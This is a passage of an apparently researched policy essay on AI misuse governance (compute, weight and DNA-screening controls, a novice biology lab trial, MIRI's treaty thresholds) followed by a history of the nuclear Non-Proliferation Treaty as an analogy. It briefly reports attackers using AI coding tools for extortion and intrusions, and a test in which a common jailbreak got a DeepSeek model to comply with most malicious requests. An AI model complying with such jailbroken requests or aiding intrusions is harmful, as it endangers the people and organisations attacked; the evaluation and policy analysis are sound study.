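- **Information security** means protecting model weights and research secrets from thieves and from employees who might leak them.
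- **AI security** covers safeguards in the product, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and checking customers' identities. A virologist could get fuller access after verification, while a new anonymous account could not.

Compute security seems the weakest of these against terrorists. The proposed location check is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it can show whether a chip has left the country but not who is using it. A group that only wants to run or fine-tune a model needs a few chips, which it can rent.

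The other measures are more promising because they apply to a small number of developers. Hendrycks and colleagues want those developers to secure their model weights only against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They consider keeping out the best foreign intelligence services implausible and damaging to try, partly because American laboratories employ so many Chinese researchers. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists, because securing one company's weights achieves nothing if another company publishes equally capable ones.

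### Novices in a laboratory

The fear of AI-assisted biological weapons rests largely on written tests, in which leading models have outperformed experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

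Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to find out for themselves how to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

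The study mainly measured how many people could grow the cells, assemble the DNA and produce the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did all three. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though chance could explain the difference. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

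The evidence points to modest help from AI and makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these people and these models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

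Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or DNA, or carry out all the steps in one continuous project. Other features made it harder, since participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. The researchers also suggest that experts may benefit more from AI because they can recognise a bad answer. A biology student with a year of practice might therefore be more dangerous with a chatbot than a beginner.

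The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. OpenAI now rates its newest models as High in biology, though not on the basis of a trial like this one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a useful rule from Luca Righetti, who later became one of the trial's senior authors: a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This evidence does not prove that AI already lets novices make a virus, and it leaves open whether AI soon will.

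### Attackers and the models they used

Cyberattacks are better evidence of misuse because many have already happened. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in about five weeks, mainly through weak passwords.

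In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team examined a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for searching the victim's computer. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. Even these attackers relied on a copy of the model that Hugging Face made available online instead of running it themselves, so the host could in principle have cut off their access.

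Most of these attackers used commercial services, but this does not show that open-weight misuse is rare, because Anthropic can search its own records for suspicious accounts and nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Reviewing accounts at a few large companies is still one of the more practical ways to scrutinise smaller actors, as long as attackers prefer those companies' models.

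### Biological tools and trailing developers

Some biological models need far less compute than a chatbot. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about a forty-fifth of the American states' threshold. President Biden's revoked threshold for biological models would have covered it, though not AlphaFold.

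The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. Such precautions seem unusual. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, though many of the others may be harmless and not need them. Leaving out data is also a limited safeguard for an open-weight model, because someone with the right expertise can fine-tune it on the missing data.

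Among developers of general-purpose models, the leaders appear to be more careful than their competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or slightly lower. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Meta and xAI are among the five richest frontier developers, so the gap isn't simply between frontier developers and everyone else.

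Testing models directly avoids the problem of secrecy. In September 2025 CAISI, using a common jailbreak, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Together with the later failure of Kimi K3's safeguards, this is fairly good evidence for the premise about carelessness, but the evidence concerns a few well-funded companies that an authority could name.

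### Duties on clouds, DNA sellers and publishers

The practical way to reach most smaller actors is through the businesses they depend on.

Cloud providers could check who rents their chips. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes identity checks on compute buyers and a global register of chips in a wider system for pausing dangerous training runs. Identity checks can reveal a company trying to assemble a large cluster under several names. They are much less useful against someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon to remove a model's safeguards, because thousands of ordinary customers place the same order. To detect that use, the provider would have to read its customers'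 code and data.

DNA suppliers are in a better position. A laboratory that needs a particular sequence usually orders it from a company that makes DNA. The company can compare the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, ask who the customer is and why they need it. The supplier examines the product rather than the model, so it doesn't matter which AI system the customer used, if any. Hong and colleagues' participants could skip this screening.

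Screening has gaps, however. A 2024 American framework applied only to buyers with federal research money, and President Trump ordered a revision of it in May 2025. AI can also help someone design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that commercial screening software had missed many such designs. After an update, it caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA as a service, so that people don't have their own synthesis machines. This would be a real burden on biologists, but a far smaller one than watching everyone who owns a computer.

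The third place to intervene is the publication of weights. A duty to test models before publication would fall on a few dozen serious developers, and the tests could include an attempt to fine-tune the safeguards away. Testing must come before release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Duties on everyone who modifies a model would be much harder to impose, because most modifiers use far too little compute to fall under the EU's guidelines and a malicious one would be unlikely to report to the authorities. The ban on publishing expert-level virologist models would also need a test that separates dangerous models from those that are only knowledgeable. A written examination is unlikely to be enough, given the laboratory results.

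### A treaty that reaches sixteen chips

MIRI is less worried about terrorists than about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI researchers draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building it. The treaty aims to hold back the frontier, but its rules also cover quite small clusters.

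| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities |

The draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need five years to reach that limit at the sustained speed assumed for the chip controls, so a secret run of that size on an unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be practical. But the same chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, so the draft offers less protection against secret improvements to an existing model.

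Governments can monitor today's frontier through big data centres because the leaders keep moving to larger runs. If a treaty stopped that growth, better methods would still increase what a given amount of compute could achieve, so the most dangerous permitted run would keep getting more dangerous. The treaty would turn a frontier target into a fixed-capability target. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year and conclude that the size of cluster to be monitored would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. If the required compute fell tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the limit would fall below a single chip in about 15 months.

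Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that frontier models could help find more efficient training methods, rapidly reducing the compute that everyone else needs.

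Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach the lowest in under two days, so enforcing it would require monitoring even smaller clusters.

MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the treaty depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but answer that a private company in control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom. That answer will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but few others.

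The draft would do less about misuse. It would prevent stronger AI models from appearing, but it preserves access to existing ones, so a criminal who has already downloaded a capable model could keep using it.

### Using the delay

Toner's case against indefinite restriction starts from the same falling costs. As a dangerous capability gets cheaper, the authorities have to watch more people, smaller purchases and more ordinary computers. This makes the policy more invasive, and also less effective because the authorities have more chances to miss something.

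Toner proposes that governments treat the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, a period when they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could guard against cyberattacks by training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software and planning for recovery. They could guard against engineered diseases by screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many related viruses, storing protective equipment and improving the detection of outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field. Bostrom had made a similar point about the first years of a dangerous technology, when only a few trained people can use it and closer screening of laboratory staff could allow time for more lasting measures.

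Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays the spread of a capability and which Toner supports. Better forecasts can also lengthen it by letting preparations start sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial that summer found modest help at most. Written tests may therefore provide a usefully early warning in biology, although people who hear several early warnings may stop preparing.

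Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but argue that it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and store equipment. This is more moderate than the indefinite restriction Toner says they defend. The two sides still disagree about how long to keep restricting a capability as enforcement gets harder, and how much to spend on restriction rather than preparation. Both favour screening DNA orders, which restricts access to a material but doesn't become more invasive as AI gets cheaper.

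### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades and judges that preparations for catastrophic risks need work but are "on track".

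Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and political capacity defences need, those that are useful however AI develops, and those that make sense only if AI remains under human control. That last assumption matters because this sort of resilience addresses misuse but is much less convincing against loss of control. Toner says the same of her adaptation buffers.

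Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting access mainly because it fails all at once. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This is a little unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who deliberately combine many imperfect measures. But it is accurate about the publication of weights, since one release defeats every effort to keep equally capable models secret. According to a summary by the education writer Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects on principle that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people who would not be responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government.

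Resilience is difficult because so many people have to act. A ban on publishing certain weights needs the cooperation of a few dozen companies, but every hospital, water company and town hall has to improve its own security. In Amazon's case from February 2026, the attacker generally moved on to easier targets when he met well-defended systems, so ordinary precautions worked even against someone with AI help. But more than 600 devices lacked those precautions, which security experts had recommended for years.

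Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI spreads slowly through the economy may even count against them here. If they are right about most organisations, slow adoption would delay defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to find money, train staff and satisfy regulators before it adopts a new defensive system, while a criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group of forecasters, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

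### When the buffer is too short

Whether a delay of several months is enough depends on the defence. A software company can often fix a known flaw in days or weeks, but getting every customer to install the fix takes longer. Replacing old control equipment in a water system can take years.

Medical defences take even longer to develop. Britain approved the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genome, and that was by far the fastest vaccine development in history. The measured delays for cyber capabilities are mostly between four and seven months. If biological capabilities spread as quickly, governments would not have time to develop and distribute a new vaccine, though they could stockpile masks. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than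 the defence. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that several new threats at once could overwhelm any attempt to adapt.

A short buffer is a reason to start building slow defences before anyone has demonstrated the capability. Protective equipment, disease monitoring and DNA screening would also help against natural epidemics and attackers without AI, so the money would not be wasted if the warning was wrong. A short buffer is also a reason to delay the publication of particular models when a known defence could be put in place within a few more months. It is a poor reason for restrictions without an end date, because they become more expensive to enforce every year. If no defence is in prospect, delay is the only option governments have, and they would need to know how much surveillance each extra month requires.

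## How nuclear nonproliferation treats states with and without weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 with no end date in view, aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It divides its 191 members into two classes. Five had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty existed and still have them. The others promise never to acquire any and to let inspectors check that they comply.

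### The treaty's articles

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons, after giving up its own. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states.

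| Article | Duty | Who has it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help states without them to get them | The five holders | Nobody routinely |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | All other members | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by tracking nuclear material |
| III(1) | To accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | All other members | The IAEA |
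| III(2) | To supply nuclear material and special equipment to states without weapons only under safeguards | All members | Exporting governments; the IAEA at the destination |
| IV | To share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible | All members | Nobody |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members | Nobody; members discuss it every five years |

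The duties subject to inspection therefore fall almost entirely on states without weapons. Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them to anyone, but it bars assistance only to states without them. One nuclear-armed state may thus help another improve its arsenal, as the United States has long done for Britain.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where peaceful use ends, and that governments settled the line by negotiation because the technology did not determine where it fell. People once drew that line very differently. Article V promises states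 without weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and extract gas.

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date for disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both hold and conclude disarmament negotiations, but the opinion isn't binding.

The treaty was originally set to last 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse, which had been their best means of putting pressure on the states that had them. A member can still withdraw under Article X by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

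### Where the inspectors go

Safeguards are a form of accounting. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declaration by comparing records, measuring samples, and installing seals and cameras. If some plutonium is missing, the state has to explain where it went.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 191 states with a safeguards agreement in force in June 2025. Five are the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty. The other 183 have comprehensive agreements. Of these, 99 have so little nuclear material that a protocol exempts them from most safeguards procedures. Thirteen of the 99 still use an old version of the protocol that suspends the agency's right to verify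 anything, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about them.

A state can cheat on a comprehensive agreement by leaving a site off its list. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement from the 1990s, gives inspectors more information and access to places the state has not declared as nuclear facilities. By June 2025, 138 of the 183 states had the protocol in force. The IAEA will consider the broader conclusion, that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only for states with the protocol. For 31 states without it, the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 could cover only declared material.

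The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. All five have voluntarily offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect selected civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. They did this partly to answer the complaint that inspections would burden other countries' nuclear industries but not their own. They have also signed Additional Protocols, but with terms written for each state.

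The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages about 38 inspectors at work worldwide each day. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) notes that the IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so their exact share of the work is not public.

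The agency does explain how it divides its effort among the other states. For each state, analysts list the ways it could obtain enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes up to five, and long term beyond that. Short routes and routes that use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium get the most inspections. A country with a large enrichment plant and no wish for a bomb will therefore get many more inspections than a hostile one with a small research reactor. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states, all with Additional Protocols. It had not yet assessed how the method would work for the five nuclear-weapon states.

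This order of work makes sense for an agency whose job is to detect new weapons programmes. If an inspector found that Russia had moved plutonium from a power station to a warhead factory, Russia would have broken at most its voluntary offer, since the treaty doesn't forbid it to make more warheads. But it also means the only nuclear inspectorate with a worldwide remit produces almost no evidence about whether the nuclear-armed states are meeting their own treaty obligations.

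### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not broken it. The test showed exporters that civilian trade could supply a weapons programme and that rules binding only the treaty's members would not prevent this.

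Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at the charity adviser Longview Philanthropy, describes the response in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In 1974 a group of exporters put Article III(2) into practice by publishing a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards. The main suppliers also began to meet in London, at first in secret, and agreed on guidelines for sensitive exports such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. This London Club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it did not join the treaty until 1992, so the group could restrain a major exporter that the treaty did not bind.

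The guidelines are voluntary, and each government enforces them through its own export licences. In 1992 the group tightened them, asking for safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, not only the item sold. India did not meet this condition, but in 2008 the group exempted it at the request of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, could then import reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. It accepted inspections at its civilian sites in return, but states that had given up weapons to qualify for the same trade had some reason to feel cheated.

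### Forecasts and results

Early forecasters first underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, then overestimated it. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months. Moeed Yusuf, a scholar cited in the Asterisk essay, surveyed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority considered further spread inevitable.

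President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had just named eight countries likely to acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had nuclear weapons by then. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built six warheads and later gave them up, and the other four never built any. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since.

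Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Six states have built them since Kennedy spoke, and one of those six later disarmed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. A world of 25 nuclear-armed states would contain 300 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, compared with 36 today. The difference gives some idea of what the forecasters feared, although most of the extra pairs would have had no quarrel.

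India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the treaty. Their agreements with the IAEA allow it to inspect only particular facilities, usually ones where a foreign supplier insisted on inspection.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was a treaty member in good standing when it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors visited the sites it declared and found nothing seriously wrong. Special UN teams uncovered and destroyed the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Additional Protocol is largely a response to this failure.

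In North Korea, detection worked better than enforcement. In the early 1990s the agency's measurements showed that the country had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. After years of negotiation, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, and is the only state to have built one after joining the treaty. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the agency could apply no safeguards there from the end of 2002 to July 2007, and has applied none since April 2009.

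Iran remains a member. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that same month. They began attacking again in February 2026. A year after the first attack, inspectors had still not returned to the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). These governments are parties to the dispute, but *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (ABC News, 2026) cites a confidential report in which the agency confirms that it could not inspect the damaged sites.

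Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The agency treats 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

With further enrichment, the stock could therefore supply about ten weapons. The air strikes destroyed equipment that inspectors had been able to count, and the agency does not know how much of the stock survived or where it is. An interim accord in June 2026 was supposed to reopen the sites. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, interpreted it as requiring inspections, but an Iranian deputy minister had just ruled them out for the time being.

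### The complaint of discrimination

When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, according to the roll call that the IAEA printed with the text. India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among those that abstained. India objected that the treaty barred new states from acquiring weapons while letting existing arsenals grow, and that it used an arbitrary date to divide states permanently into those with weapons and those without. Indian politicians have called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

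Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that letting some states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others would be unfair even if the nuclear states behaved perfectly. They also argue that the nuclear states have not kept the promise they made in exchange, which was to pursue disarmament.

Their record on that promise is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 12,241 warheads across all nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian. The two largest holders have therefore cut their arsenals by about four-fifths, which critics of Article VI tend to overlook. But they made most of these cuts decades ago, under agreements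 with each other rather than under the treaty. New START, the last agreement limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Several holders are modernising their weapons, and China is building more.

Many states without nuclear weapons lost patience and in 2017 adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids all its members to possess them and makes no distinction between classes of states. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so for now it binds only states that had already renounced nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will gradually make possessing them disreputable, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons.

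Defenders of the NPT answer that it benefits countries without weapons at least as much as those with them. A country without weapons usually has more to fear from a neighbour's secret programme than from an arsenal on another continent, and inspections let each neighbour prove that it has no such programme. Regional treaties work the same way. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone, including Brazil and Argentina, which had both run nuclear programmes outside the NPT. Refusing the unequal bargain would not have disarmed the superpowers, and more countries would probably have acquired weapons, each with its own reasons to keep them.

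This defence is convincing where the danger comes from another state without weapons, or where a holder has promised protection. It is much less convincing for a country threatened by a holder. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for security assurances, including one from Russia, which later invaded it. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have deterred anyone, but other governments almost certainly noticed what happened. The defence also doesn't excuse the holders from their obligations under Article VI, which they haven't fully met, even if the treaty benefits both sides.

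### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty about every five years, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They failed to adopt one in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. On 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row.

The 2026 NPT review conference failed to agree on a text, and the immediate cause was a draft sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to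 the members because he could see that they did not agree.

By the time the review conference ended without consensus, its draft outcome document promised little on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with a late one. Negotiators had dropped or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and criticism of growing arsenals. They had also removed the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to delete specific commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's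 failure on these states' resistance as well as the Iran war.

The American delegate had been ready to accept the final text and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. An agreement would have changed less than the quarrel suggests, since the treaty's legal duties continue without one. For states without weapons, the text's most useful provision was probably a structured discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next conference, a modest start on examining Article VI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises regardless of how the nuclear-weapon states treated their own. So far no state has left the treaty over disarmament, but the next review is not until 2031.

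### How much the treaty explains

Nearly all the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them. This is limited evidence that the treaty restrained them, because a government that doesn't want the bomb loses little by signing, while one that does can stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. South Africa had already decided to dismantle its warheads when it joined in 1991, and membership gave it a way to prove that decision.

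McNamara's list is a rough test of a rival explanation, that states went without the bomb because an ally protected them. Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection and never built weapons. India, Israel and South Africa, which had no formal guarantee from a nuclear power, all built the bomb, as did China, which had fallen out with its Soviet ally. Sweden is the exception, since it was neutral and still gave up its programme. Eight cases can't settle the matter, and Britain and France built weapons despite their alliance with the United States. But the pattern fits the account in Asterisk, in which both superpowers offered allies protection on condition that they did without a bomb.

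Cost and lack of interest also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get the bomb, but few leaders wanted one that badly. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building one. He compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more of a signal than a barrier.

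The better evidence for the treaty comes from the members that did seek the bomb. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all pursued secret work of some kind, and so far only North Korea is known to have built a weapon. War, air strikes, sanctions and diplomacy did the most to stop the others. But because the treaty made a secret programme a breach of a promise, it was easier to get UN sanctions and to persuade exporters to refuse sales. The treaty probably had little to do with most states never seeking the bomb, but it probably did more to make the attempt slow, expensive and risky for the few that tried.

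## Nuclear nonproliferation as a model and a warning for AI

When Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an AI licensing agency in May 2023, he named the IAEA as a precedent, as Röhrlich recalls. People often make the comparison only to convey how dangerous AI might be. It can also serve as an argument for a particular policy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Making the dangerous thing requires a scarce physical input that authorities can track.
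2. Only a few actors control that input.
3. Denying it to aspirants, the actors that want the technology and don't yet have it, prevents the worst outcomes.
4. Governments should therefore track advanced chips and keep them from aspirants, as they do with enriched uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues reach almost exactly this conclusion in their plan for compute security. None of the steps refers to the actors that already have the technology, which for AI are the frontier developers and their home governments. A policy that followed the argument closely would therefore place few duties on the companies whose agents broke into other people's computers in 2026.

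### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the stages of uranium processing and AI development in an appendix. Mills turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the product can fuel a power station or, if the share is high enough, a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. All these stages are slow and expensive, and outsiders can potentially monitor them.

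Sastry and colleagues correct their own comparison by noting that a chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Nuclear analysts judge such a plant by its breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for a cluster of chips is the time it needs to complete a large training run. At the sustained speed assumed for the chip controls above, 10,000 H100s need about ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 need about four weeks. An inspector could estimate that time from the number of chips without seeing any code.

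Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. He also cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a chip register could leave out phones, laptops and nearly all other devices.

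The number of manufacturers is a better guide to how easily governments could restrict new supply than to how easily they could control chips already sold. The five richest frontier developers used the equivalent of about six million H100s at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the world's total. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how many chips authorities could not quickly locate, and notes that some may be in military facilities.

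### A chip treaty and "Chips for Peace"

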